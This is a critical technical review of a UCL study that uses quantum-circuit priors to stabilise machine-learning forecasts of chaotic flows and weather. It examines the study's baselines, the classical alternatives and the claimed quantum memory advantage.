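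| | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Kolmogorov flow |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories in the data | 1,200 | 40 |
| Share kept for testing | 10% | 10% |
| Length of rollout | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Reduction in prediction error, first 100 steps | 17.25% ± 5.25% | 6.57% ± 3.68% |
| Reduction in energy-spectrum error | 29.36% ± 9.01% | 14.16% |

The prediction error is the mean squared error of the predicted fields. The energy spectrum shows how the energy of the fluctuations is distributed across long and short wavelengths.

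In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, the model without the Q-Prior reproduced the general striped pattern, but the stripes gradually drifted from their true positions. It also produced extreme values too often. The Q-Prior helped most with extreme values, cutting the error for those beyond ±4 by a factor of nearly 100.

In the Kolmogorov flow, the version without the Q-Prior broke up the bands in the average velocity field and had too much energy at long and intermediate wavelengths. The Q-Prior reduced both errors. Both versions made the distribution of velocities slightly too broad, with too low a peak.

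The "about a fifth" improvement in news reports is presumably the 17.25%, which came from an emulated circuit. The study's abstract describes both Kuramoto–Sivashinsky figures as gains "relative to classical baselines", but both use a single baseline, the same Koopman model without a Q-Prior. The abstract also presents the 17.25% as an improvement in the accuracy of the predicted distribution, although the results section defines it by the error of the predicted fields over the first 100 steps.

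That measure is rather short-range for a method meant to provide long-run stability. In the Kolmogorov flow, 100 steps are a fifth of a Lyapunov time, according to the team's main figure. A better forecast over this period is useful, but it doesn't show that the model keeps the right statistics after the true trajectory becomes unpredictable. The spectra and velocity distributions are better evidence of that.

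The Kolmogorov result is also less certain than the other. The test share is only four trajectories, and the 6.57% difference is less than twice its stated margin. If the margin is a standard error, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues also list only 320 snapshots per trajectory, so most of a 1,000-step rollout would have no true field to compare against unless they had longer simulations.

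### The channel flow: from a static field to a moving one

Only the channel flow was forecast with a hardware-trained Q-Prior. It also shows the most striking contrast between forecasts with and without a Q-Prior, although there is no headline percentage for the improvement. Without a Q-Prior, the predicted flow had almost no turbulent kinetic energy. With one, trained on either the emulator or Garnet, the fluctuations persisted through 1,000 steps and were strongest in roughly the right places. The energy spectrum also improved, mainly at short wavelengths.

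These results are plotted fields and curves. The data had 595 snapshots, fewer than the number of steps in the rollout, so the later part of the forecast could be compared only with the flow's statistics. The plot of average velocity at each distance from the wall doesn't distinguish the versions, because they all agreed well with published simulations. Even the version that had collapsed to a frozen average field agreed, because that field has the correct average velocity.

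In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues quantified a similar comparison, using new Q-Priors and a simulator. One Q-Prior described velocities at single points, and the other also described pairs of points. Both kept the forecast from collapsing. The version with pairs reduced the typical error in the logarithm of the energy spectrum from 0.20 to 0.05. For the speeds, it also reduced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0.06 to 0.003.

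The distance of 0.06 is surprisingly small for a forecast that had almost stopped moving. For any given speed, the collapsed forecast had the share of slower fluid right to within six percentage points. This is probably because fluid near a wall is always slow and fluid in the middle is always fast, so even a frozen field contains a wide range of speeds. The penalty kept the flow moving even though it had only this slight mismatch to correct. This suggests that the collapse was fairly easy to prevent, which makes it more important to compare the penalty with other simple remedies.

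Removing the Q-Prior also removes the KL, MMD and peak terms from the loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a statistical penalty can prevent the collapse, but it can't show whether the source of the target statistics matters.

### The neural operators

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with two larger AI models that learn to predict each field from the one before it. A Fourier neural operator splits the field into waves of different lengths, adjusts the longer ones with learned weights and turns the result back into a field. A parallel path handles local detail. The Markov neural operator is similar but has additional training meant to keep chaotic forecasts stable.

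| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Koopman model | 4,534,872 |
| Fourier neural operator | 35,971,333 |
| Markov neural operator | 45,823,681 |
| Q-Prior (added to the Koopman model) | Under 300 |
| Large classical prior (added to the Koopman model) | 124,418 |
| Small classical prior (added to the Koopman model) | 300 |

The published comparison shows snapshots of the channel flow between steps 10 and 100. Both neural operators drifted from the true flow, either smoothing it out or adding unphysical patterns.

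The Fourier and Markov operators were very large for the amount of training data. The training set had about 476 snapshots of 4,096 values each, or just under two million numbers. The Fourier operator had 18 parameters for each of those numbers, and the Markov operator had 23. Models this large can easily memorise so little data, so their size doesn't make them strong baselines, and smaller versions might have done better.

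The Markov operator's stability training makes the model pull very energetic states back towards normal. This prevents a forecast from blowing up, but it does not revive one whose fluctuations are dying out.

All the models had to predict the next field from a single field and then run on their own output. This treats them equally but may not show each at its best. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually train neural operators in other ways, and that small errors build up when the models have to work one step at a time. A common remedy is to train over several steps in a row, so that the model becomes less sensitive to its own errors. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues say that any of the models, including their own, could be trained this way. Doing so might have prevented the collapse without any Q-Prior.

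Neither neural operator had a statistical penalty, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the model and the penalty. Adding the Q-Prior to the Fourier operator would separate them.

Weak comparisons are common in both fields the study combines. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, and found that 60 of them had used a weak version of that method. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the UCL team, which didn't test its method against a competing numerical solver. The paper's abstract claims that the forecasts "outperform leading PDE solvers", but those solvers are the two neural operators. A conventional solver produced the data used as the truth.

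In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested 12 quantum machine-learning models on 160 small classification datasets. Ordinary classical models did better overall, and removing the entanglement from a quantum model often made no difference or helped. The UCL team could test the effect of entanglement on an emulator by leaving out the CZ gates, retraining the circuit and repeating the forecasts. The histogram would fit less well, but the forecasts might not suffer, since a much noisier Q-Prior worked almost as well as the best one.

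### The classical prior that locked up

One of the team's comparisons addresses the Q-Prior's quantum origin. Wang and colleagues replaced the Q-Prior with a prior from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into realistic samples. They trained the autoencoder on single velocity values from the channel flow and used its output to guide the same Koopman model.

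With 124,418 parameters, this classical prior reproduced the flow's large-scale statistics about as well as the Q-Prior did. But after step 20, the predicted flow began to lock into a nearly static pattern, and it had slightly too little energy at the shortest wavelengths. With only 300 parameters, the autoencoder didn't train stably and produced an overly smooth result. The team concludes that the Q-Prior needs fewer parameters and sustains the flow better.

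The conclusion about parameter economy depends on which classical model is used for comparison. An autoencoder is an unusual tool for learning the distribution of a single number. A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, is simpler. A mixture of 100 curves has 299 adjustable parameters (100 centres, 100 widths and 99 independent weights) and could follow a smooth histogram closely. The failure of a 300-parameter autoencoder is therefore weak evidence about what classical models of that size can do.

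It is also unclear why a slightly different prior would make a forecast freeze, since a realistic snapshot that never changed could satisfy either prior. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small differences between the two priors build up over a long rollout. That is possible, but the forecasting model's random starting values could also determine whether it freezes. Training the model several times with each prior would show which explanation is right.

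The follow-up includes a fairer test of small classical models, using weather data from pairs of places. Wang and colleagues compared a 170-parameter quantum circuit with a 169-parameter Gaussian mixture and two other classical models with 128 and 61 parameters. The covariance matters most in this test, and the emulated circuit's error on it was 0.02%, compared with 0.37% for the best classical model. But the classical models were competitive on other measures, and an error of 0.37% is unlikely to make a noticeable difference to a forecasting model.

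### The missing histogram, and what classical statistics can do

The most direct control would have been to replace the Q-Prior with the histogram of the channel-flow data. A perfectly trained circuit would reproduce that histogram, so the forecasts would have to be equally good. The circuit could do better only through its errors, for instance if noise smoothed the distribution in a helpful way.

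The 22 million velocity values average about 86,000 in each of 256 bins. With that much data, a compact model has little sampling noise to average out, though doing so can be a real advantage when data are scarce.

A classical method of this kind already existed. In *DySLIM*, Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a forecasting model with a penalty for differences between the distributions of predicted and observed states, taking the observed distribution directly from the data. Wang and colleagues say DySLIM inspired their combination of penalties, and the DySLIM study had already used their Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data. A comparison on the same data would have been natural, but DySLIM isn't among their baselines.

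One reason the researchers give for preferring the quantum route is that methods like DySLIM have to estimate the invariant measure from samples of trajectories, which they argue can be slow and inaccurate for high-dimensional systems. The Q-Prior has the same limitation, because its training also draws samples from simulated snapshots, and the circuit adds a second approximation.

By the time of the follow-up, the team called such training "established practice" and said its own addition was the quantum prior, which supplies the target. The follow-up also has the best evidence so far on whether the prior matters for forecasts.

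Wang and colleagues trained a Koopman model on the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and the test data 2016 and 2017. The model predicted one day at a time, up to ten days ahead. Its statistical penalty was

λ · ‖Σ̂ − Σ_Q‖²

where Σ̂ is a covariance calculated from the forecast and Σ_Q is the target from the quantum circuit. The covariance describes how strongly the values at two places rise and fall together.

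The penalty improved the anomaly correlation by 10% to 39%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. This measure compares predicted and observed departures from normal conditions, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The largest relative gain was at ten days, where the correlation rose from 0.082 to 0.114. Both values are too low for a useful forecast, and the team presents the long-range benefit as stability rather than skill at predicting particular weather.

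The team then ran a control with a scale-matched classical covariance as the target. From this, the team concluded that the stabilising effect came from training on invariant statistics. The quantum circuit was one way to provide the statistic, but the forecast didn't depend on using the circuit.

A second weather experiment points the same way. Here the target was the alignment of large atmospheric waves in two bands of latitude, and the team calculated it directly from the training data. Continuing from a common starting point, it trained four versions of the model and measured the anomaly correlation after six days:

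| Added penalty | Correlation at six days |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2595 |
| Covariance from the Q-Prior | 0.2694 |
| Wave alignment, calculated from the data | 0.2740 |
| Both | 0.2817 |

The statistic calculated directly from the data helped the forecasts at least as much as the one from the quantum circuit. This shows that a classically calculated target can improve forecasts in the team's own model. The two statistics describe different things, so the comparison doesn't show which source is better.

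This evidence makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that a plain histogram would have rescued the channel-flow forecast, so the burden of proof is on anyone who favors the quantum explanation. A convincing test would train the same channel-flow model several times with each of four priors: the plain histogram, a Gaussian mixture, the emulated circuit and the Garnet circuit. Each version would get the same number of attempts at choosing the penalty's weight.

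### An independent group with a different quantum prior

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reused the UCL team's Koopman models and data for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the Kolmogorov flow. Most of the Chinese group work at TuringQ, which develops light-based quantum computers, so they have an interest in quantum computing but no obvious stake in the success of IQM's hardware.

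They built a different circuit and ran it in simulation. It takes a property of the system, such as the Reynolds number, as an input, so one trained circuit can provide statistics for a range of conditions. They also chose richer statistics than the velocity at single points. In addition to the two UCL systems, they tested Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

| System | Statistic in the prior | Error without prior | Error with prior | Reduction |
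|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | Joint distribution of two quantities | 74.5 | 50.0 | 32.9% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Joint distribution of slope and curvature | 3.413 | 3.364 | 1.42% |
| Kolmogorov flow | Spectrum of the fluid's local spin | 196.3 | 66.7 | 66.0% |

The results confirm that a statistical penalty can help the UCL team's model, but the pattern of improvements is very different. The UCL team's largest improvement was on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where Zhou and colleagues found their smallest. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues used other statistics, trained for 100 epochs instead of 500, and measured errors over 500 steps for this system and 318 for the Kolmogorov flow. They also trained only one model with the prior and one without it for each system, so a difference of 1.42% could easily be chance. Still, quantum priors don't seem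 to produce a 17.25% improvement consistently.

The large gain for the Kolmogorov flow came mostly from correcting the forecast's average field. Without the prior, the forecast settled into almost motionless bands by step 100, and its average field was badly wrong. A forecast's total error is the error in the average field plus the error in the fluctuations around it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the prior reduced the average-field error from 96.7 to 0.6, which accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement of 129.6. A penalty on the average field alone, which takes one line of ordinary code, might have achieved much of this gain.

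The Lorenz test had a stronger baseline, since its training already used a classical method to compare the distributions of predicted and observed states. The quantum prior improved on this by a third, but it did so by adding a joint distribution that the group could also have taken from the data. For all three systems, the group trained the forecasting model on trajectories from the same conditions used in the tests, so the true statistics were available even where the quantum prior hadn't been trained on them.

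In this study, the researchers trained a small classical network to produce the same Lorenz statistics as their quantum circuit. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 0.69 means no overlap, the network's average error under new conditions was 0.0012, compared with 0.0005 for the circuit. Its error was still well below 0.005, their threshold for a good prior. They didn't use the classical prior in a forecast, so this study, like the original, doesn't compare forecasts made with quantum and classical priors.

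Zhou and colleagues also trained the UCL team's type of circuit on the Lorenz statistics. With eight qubits, eight layers and 192 adjustable angles, the circuit had an error of 0.071. Zhou's circuit had an error of 0.0006 under the same conditions, but it used 2,976 parameters and started from a state based on averages of the data. When Zhou's team gave the UCL design a similar start and about as many parameters, its average error under new conditions was almost as low as that of Zhou's circuit. The UCL design can therefore learn such a distribution, but apparently not at the small size that the UCL team presents as its main strength.

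### The UCL team's replies

Wang and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They don't claim an "unassailable advantage", and they note that better classical algorithms have overtaken many earlier claims of quantum advantage. They also accept that large classical generative models might produce equally good forecasts, but they think such models still couldn't match the way a quantum state compresses high-dimensional data.

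That defence changes the claim from one about forecast quality to one about how compactly the prior represents the statistics. A smaller prior doesn't improve forecasts over a larger one with the same statistics, and the prior isn't needed once the forecasting model is trained.

The researchers also suggest why the Q-Prior might be better as well as smaller. Chaotic flows contain correlations between distant places, and entangled qubits may capture these more naturally than classical models do. This could matter for priors that describe many places at once, but it can't explain the original channel-flow result if, as seems likely, the circuit learned only velocities at single points.

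The follow-up weakens the case that forecasts need such complex statistics. In one weather test, the model's six-day correlation was 0.3177 without a statistical penalty, 0.3255 when the penalty targeted the covariance, and only 0.3294 when it targeted the complete joint distribution of the two places. In the channel flow, adding relations between four, six and eight points made no clear difference once the model had learned about pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that flows have much high-order structure but that forecasting models benefit mainly from simple statistics. These are also the easiest statistics for an ordinary computer to calculate. The team suggests looking for exceptions in extreme events and rare transitions, where simple statistics may not be enough.

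## Theory: whether the quantum circuit has a memory advantage

The ten-qubit Q-Prior uses about as much memory as a plain histogram of the same velocities, so the published experiment doesn't demonstrate a quantum memory advantage. A prior that describes many points of a flow at once could have one, because a table of every combination of values at those points soon becomes too large to store. The UCL team has since proved an advantage in reading statistics out of such a prior, but the proof assumes that whoever reads them out doesn't know the circuit's angles, which the team does know.

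### The claim and the argument for it

Wang and colleagues claim "a representational and memory advantage that translates directly into a performance advantage". The claim is about compactness, not speed. They believe the advantage comes from a quantum principle that nobody has replicated classically for this application, though they don't call the advantage unassailable. Coveney went further, telling the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that a comparable classical model would need "orders of magnitude more parameters" to capture the correlations in a ten-qubit Q-Prior.

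The argument starts from the 2ⁿ amplitudes of an n-qubit state. If a user could store one number in each amplitude and read them all back, 50 qubits would hold about a quadrillion numbers. Holevo's bound, a theorem from 1973, rules this out. Suppose a sender encodes a message X in n qubits, and a receiver measures them and gets the result Y. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ n bits

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the amount that the result reveals about the message. Ten qubits deliver at most ten bits, and each further copy of the state adds at most ten more. Recovering the whole list of amplitudes therefore takes a number of copies that grows exponentially with n.

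Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by not recovering the list. The forecasting model needs only a statistical summary, which a moderate number of samples provides. The team describes this as circumventing Holevo's bound, although the bound still applies to the samples, as it does to any measurement results.

Whether a quantum state stores data better than a classical one depends on what the receiver wants to know. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each case. Suppose the sender holds a vector of 2ⁿ numbers, and the receiver wants to know whether it lies in a certain subspace or at right angles to it. The sender provably needs only about n qubits, compared with about 2^(n/2) classical bits, so the saving is exponential. If the receiver wants the vector's overlap with another vector, the quantum encoding has no advantage. Nobody has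 shown that learning the statistics of a turbulent flow is like the subspace problem.

The UCL team's case that it might be rests on the structure of chaos. A dissipative chaotic system (one that loses energy, as a turbulent flow does) settles onto a strange attractor, a set of states with detail at every scale. Its long-run distribution can link distant parts of the system. Many classical models connect each variable directly to only a few others, whereas entangling gates can link all the qubits after relatively few layers. The steps of the argument are on very different footings:

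| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An n-qubit state has 2ⁿ amplitudes | Established |
| Measuring n qubits yields at most n bits | Proved |
| The samples needed to estimate the training loss grow only polynomially with the number of angles | General result from statistical learning theory |
| A chaotic system's long-run distribution contains far less information than 2ⁿ numbers | Assumed to be typical of physical systems |
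| Local classical models need too many parameters to represent that distribution | Open, according to the supplement |
| A quantum circuit of moderate size can represent it | Partly heuristic, according to the supplement |

The assumption that the distribution contains little information also makes a compact classical description more likely. The case for a quantum advantage therefore depends on the step about local classical models, which is still open.

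That step also covers only some classical models. The supplement names Markov random fields with a finite range, Boltzmann machines with limited connections, and convolutional networks. An autoregressive model, which generates values one at a time, can make each value depend on all the earlier ones. It also produces samples directly, so it avoids the slow random walks that the supplement presents as a weakness of classical sampling.

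The argument also concerns a much larger object than the one Garnet learned. It is about distributions over whole flow states, where the number of bits is proportional to the number of values in a state. The channel-flow slice has 4,096 values, so it would take 4,096 qubits even at one bit per value, while Garnet's circuit had ten.

### What the storage figures measure

Wang and colleagues support the memory claim with a comparison of file sizes. For the channel flow, they set about 500 megabytes of simulation data against about 2 megabytes of circuit files. Their figures for the circuit files differ between the main table and the supplement's calculations:

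| System | Raw data, main table | Circuit files, main table | Circuit files, supplement's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 300 MB | 0.25 MB | 1.2 MB |
| Kolmogorov flow | 400 MB | 0.40 MB | 0.44 MB, for one trajectory of 160 MB |
| Channel flow | 500 MB | 2.3 MB | 2.5 MB |

The compression factor for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is thus either 1,200 or 250. The smaller file size, 0.25 megabytes, may be a mistake, because the supplement gives the same size for the raw data of a single trajectory. For the Kolmogorov flow, the 400-megabyte figure matches neither the 160 megabytes of one trajectory nor the 6.4 gigabytes of all 40. The channel-flow figures are more consistent, and a separate table lists 2.0 megabytes for the Garnet version.

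All these ratios compare a summary with the data that it summarises. A fairer test is to compare the circuit with another summary of the same data, using 8 bytes for each number:

| Description of the velocities | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the Garnet circuit | 240 | 1,920 bytes |
| Histogram with 256 bins | 256 | 2,048 bytes |
| Histogram with 1,024 bins | 1,024 | 8,192 bytes |
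| Average and standard deviation | 2 | 16 bytes |

The team used 256 bins on Garnet, so the circuit needs 128 bytes less memory than the histogram, a saving of about 6%. The finer histogram needs 4.3 times as much memory as the circuit.

By the team's own accounting, with one circuit for each of 595 snapshots, histograms compress the data more than the circuits do. A set of 595 histograms with 256 bins each would take 1.2 megabytes, which compresses the 500 megabytes by a factor of 410. The factor for the Garnet circuits is 250, because their files contain more than the bare angles. The large ratios come mostly from discarding information. Storing only an average and a standard deviation for each snapshot would compress the data more than 50,000 times, without any quantum advantage.

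The strongest case for a memory advantage is the fifteen-qubit emulated circuit. Its 300 angles take 2,400 bytes, while a histogram with 32,768 bins takes 262,144 bytes, 109 times as much. But a velocity distribution is usually smooth, so neighbouring bins have nearly the same height. A classical program could store every hundredth value and interpolate the rest.

Wang and colleagues also estimate that a classical neural network would need about 250,000 parameters to represent an arbitrary distribution over 1,024 outcomes. The classical minimum must be lower, because the 1,024 probabilities add up to 1, so 1,023 numbers specify them exactly.

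The angles also can't fully replace the histogram. Someone has to run the circuit to get probabilities from them, and angles trained on Garnet partly compensate for that chip's errors, so another machine would produce a somewhat different distribution. The Kullback–Leibler penalty requires a probability for every bin, so the training program has to hold the full histogram in memory anyway.

Wang and colleagues envisage computing centres exchanging Q-Priors instead of raw datasets. A centre would still need the snapshots to train a forecasting model, because a Q-Prior doesn't describe how the system changes over time. At 64 × 64 points in single precision, all 595 snapshots take 9.7 megabytes, much less than 500 megabytes.

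### The follow-up: several points at once

A circuit has more room for an advantage if it describes several points jointly. Wang, Xue and Coveney examine this case in a follow-up paper with Minh Chung of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre. They posted it on 11 June 2026 as *Foundations of Practical Quantum Advantage in Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Chaos*. By October they had retitled it *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures* and expanded its argument from two stages to three.

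With q qubits, and so 2^q velocity bins, for each of k points, a complete table of the joint distribution needs

2^(kq) − 1

numbers. Two points with five qubits each need 1,023, three points need 32,767, and six need about a billion. Wang and colleagues show that a circuit needs only polynomially many angles, on the condition that a circuit of polynomial size can produce the distribution to the required accuracy. In the weather test, a circuit with 170 angles represented the distribution for two points.

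The circuit's exponential saving is relative to the table, but a compact classical model also takes less memory than the table. For six points, a joint normal distribution needs only 27 numbers: six averages and 21 variances and covariances. It can't capture non-normal features, but richer classical models, such as mixtures or autoregressive networks, don't need a billion parameters either. The circuit had a smaller covariance error in the weather comparison, but that comparison used two points, so it doesn't show that the gap grows exponentially.

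### Reading two copies together

The proven quantum advantage is in the read-out of Pauli strings, which assign X, Y, Z or nothing to each qubit. Z means reading the qubit directly and counting 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. X and Y mean rotating the qubit before reading it, which reveals information about the phases of the amplitudes. The value of a string is the average product of these results, and n qubits have 4ⁿ strings.

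A single qubit shows how two copies help. Suppose its amplitudes are 0.866 for 0 and 0.5 for 1. Its average is then 0.866 for X, 0 for Y and 0.5 for Z. Measuring one copy can't give all three, because a measurement of Z destroys the information about X. A Bell measurement acts on two copies together and has four possible outcomes. Each outcome fixes the products XX, YY and ZZ at the same time:

| Outcome | Probability | XX | YY | ZZ |
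|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ⁺ | 0.500 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Φ⁻ | 0.125 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ψ⁺ | 0.375 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ψ⁻ | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The averages are 0.75 for XX, 0 for YY and 0.25 for ZZ. These are the squares of the single qubit's X, Y and Z values, so one set of measurements gives the sizes of all three but not their signs. For larger registers, the experimenter makes a Bell measurement on each pair of corresponding qubits and multiplies the results.

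The theorem compares how many copies of the state two kinds of experimenter need. Both make their measurements before learning which Pauli string they have to estimate. An experimenter who measures pairs can estimate the size of every string in a chosen set U to within η, with a probability of failure of at most δ, by using

M ≥ (2/η⁴) · ln(2|U|/δ)

pairs, where |U| is the number of strings in the set. The team used η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. The formula then gives about 3,700 pairs for a single string, whatever the number of qubits. For all 4.3 billion strings of a 16-qubit state it gives about 31,000. An experimenter who measures one copy at a time needs a number of copies that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ. The proof uses a framework that Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues published in 2022 for learning about unknown quantum states.

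The disadvantaged experimenter may choose each measurement based on earlier results and keep classical notes, but may not store a quantum state or measure two copies together. Much of the research on learning from quantum experiments calls this approach "classical", although both sides of the comparison use quantum equipment. The classical learner in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Quantum Advantage in Machine Learning* (2021) measures after every run of a quantum process and keeps only the result. UChicago PME, an engineering school at the University of Chicago, reported an experiment in which entangled measurements took less than 15 minutes, while a "classical, entanglement-free approach" would have taken 20 million years.

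The theorem also assumes that the experimenter can't use the circuit's angles. That is reasonable for an unknown state from nature, but the UCL team trained the circuit and has its angles. An ordinary computer can use them to calculate the 65,536 amplitudes of a 16-qubit state and then the exact expectation value of any Pauli string, including its sign, without using any copies of the state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the calculation as a separate problem of classical simulation. The simulation could become hard for large, deep circuits, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

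The lower bound also applies only to the worst case. The proof uses states that are almost pure noise, except for a faint contribution from one unknown Pauli string. A trained Q-Prior comes from a known type of circuit with a few hundred angles, so it may be much easier to learn about.

The advantage also doesn't apply to the statistics the forecasts mainly used. Probabilities, covariances and ordinary correlations depend only on strings made of Z. Measuring single copies in the usual way gives the values of all those strings at once, including their signs, and needs fewer copies than the Bell method.

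The team gave X and Y a physical meaning by encoding the direction of the channel flow at each point as the phase of a qubit. The corresponding strings measure the order among those directions. This order fell from 0.882 for four points to 0.650 for six and 0.425 for eight. The team calculated these values from the simulation data on ordinary computers, so the quantum read-out wasn't necessary.

Wang and colleagues also report that 200 copy pairs are enough to measure the eight-point value to within 20%. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which the measured signal is (0.425/2⁸)², or about three millionths. An average over 200 measurements can't normally resolve a number that small.

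### The hardware and weather tests

The team tested the Bell read-out on circuits it had trained on weather data. It used IQM's 20-qubit Garnet chip for two copies of up to ten qubits each, and the 54-qubit Emerald chip for copies of 12 to 16 qubits. The read-out typically needed 500 to 800 pairs of copies in simulation and 100 to 1,600 on the hardware, and this number did not grow exponentially with the number of qubits. The team compared this with classical shadows, which measures single copies and would need about 1.1 billion of them at 16 qubits.

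This confirms that the protocol runs on real chips, but the result is less striking than the gap of about a million suggests. The theorem guarantees growth of only 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 at 16 qubits before constant factors, so much of the gap comes from the particular method used in the comparison.

The tolerance of 0.2 is also generous. The squares of all the Pauli values of a noise-free state add up to 2ⁿ, so at 16 qubits, at most 1.6 million of the 4.3 billion strings can have a value above 0.2 in magnitude. An estimate of zero would therefore be within the tolerance for more than 99.9% of the strings. The method is useful for finding the rare large values. On the hardware, it recovered large values of the flow's directional order to within 0.2, but noise obscured the small ones.

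In the weather test, the covariance penalty reduced the typical error of the two-day forecast by about 13%. Beyond one day, the model also had a higher anomaly correlation than two neural operators trained under the same conditions. The comparison left out leading AI weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which use finer grids and more variables. The UCL model's six-day anomaly correlations were about half the 0.6 that meteorologists commonly regard as the minimum for a useful forecast. In a separate test, the ten-day correlation was 0.137 with the covariance penalty alone and 0.147 with an added penalty on the alignment of atmospheric waves.

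None of these forecasts used the two-copy advantage, because ordinary sampling was enough for the covariance and the wave target came directly from the data. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that the work met their two conditions for a practical advantage "at complementary levels". This seems to mean the proof covers the read-out, while the practical benefit appears in the forecasts. They fairly described the result as "a candidate route" to practical quantum advantage.

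The follow-up addresses several objections to the original study. The Q-Prior now covers relations between places, so entanglement has a clear purpose, and the team states the conditions for its theorem. The follow-up also adds classical models of similar size and the classical-covariance control. It still doesn't include the plain-histogram test for the channel flow or a forecast that benefits from a statistic only a quantum computer could supply.

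### Whether larger circuits can still be trained

The follow-up assumes that a compact circuit exists for a complicated distribution, but training may still fail to find it.

The main danger is what researchers call a barren plateau, a region where the loss hardly changes whichever way the angles move. In a deep circuit with random angles, a typical Pauli string has a value of about

1/√(2ⁿ + 1)

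and the slopes of the loss shrink in a similar way. At ten qubits this is 0.03. With 20,000 shots, the random error in an average is about 0.007, so the training can still see which way to go. At 50 qubits the value is 0.00000003, and detecting it would take about 10¹⁵ shots. At 12,000 shots per second, that is almost 3,000 years for one measurement.

In the original study, Wang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed to estimate a Born machine's gradients "ideally" grows only polynomially with the number of qubits. That holds for a fixed accuracy, which isn't enough if the gradient itself shrinks exponentially. Their training algorithm also starts from angles chosen at random over the full range, which risks such shrinking gradients in a large, deep circuit.

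The MMD loss can help or hurt, depending on its kernel. Take a simple kernel that gives 1 for identical strings and multiplies by a constant c, between 0 and 1, for every bit that differs. Expanding the loss gives a sum over all groups S of qubits:

L = Σ ((1+c)/2)^(n−|S|) · ((1−c)/2)^|S| · (Z_S in the data − Z_S in the circuit)²

Here Z_S is the average product of the Z results in the group, and |S| is the number of qubits in it. The weights favour groups of about n(1−c)/2 qubits. With c = 0.5, that is 2 or 3 qubits out of 10, but 12 or 13 out of 50. In a circuit with few layers, the averages usually stay large enough to measure for small groups but shrink for large ones. Raising c to 0.9 would reduce the typical group in a 50-qubit circuit to 2 or 3 qubits.

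However, the loss then depends very little on relations among many qubits, which are the ones that might justify using a quantum circuit. A distribution defined mainly by small groups of qubits is also easier for a classical model to learn. Other remedies involve a similar trade-off. Circuits with few layers are easier to train but often easy to simulate, and starting from angles found on a simulator leaves much of the work to a conventional computer.

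The published results don't show how large a circuit can be trained. The largest trained circuits in the follow-up have 16 qubits. A useful next test would be to train circuits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 qubits on joint statistics and record how the slopes and the final error change. An emulator can handle all of these sizes, so the test wouldn't need quantum hardware.

### Earlier advantages that classical methods matched

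Several quantum advantages in data analysis have disappeared once someone found a better classical algorithm. Huang and colleagues describe a quantum method for recommendation systems that appeared exponentially faster than any classical one, until researchers matched it with a classical algorithm that uses random sampling.

The same trick works for estimating the overlap of two enormous vectors x and y of length 1. A quantum computer can do this quickly if it already holds both as quantum states. A classical program can pick position i with probability xᵢ² and record yᵢ/xᵢ. The average of these records is

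Σ xᵢ² · (yᵢ/xᵢ) = Σ xᵢyᵢ

which is the overlap. For x = (0.8, 0.6) and y = (0.6, 0.8), the program records 0.75 in 64% of cases and 1.33 in the other 36%, for an average of 0.96. The number of samples for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. The quantum method had looked exponentially better because the comparison gave the classical program no comparable way of sampling the data.

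QIML is open to the same kind of challenge, because its training data are already classical samples. A classical program can try to estimate any statistic that the circuit learns from those samples.

Huang and colleagues accept that quantum memory can have advantages, but say these typically require an input much larger than the available memory. The channel-flow data don't meet that condition, because they take up 500 megabytes and the graphics processor that trained the forecasting model has 80 gigabytes of memory. Even if the data were too large to store, a classical program could compute a histogram or a covariance by reading one snapshot at a time, updating its totals and deleting the snapshot.
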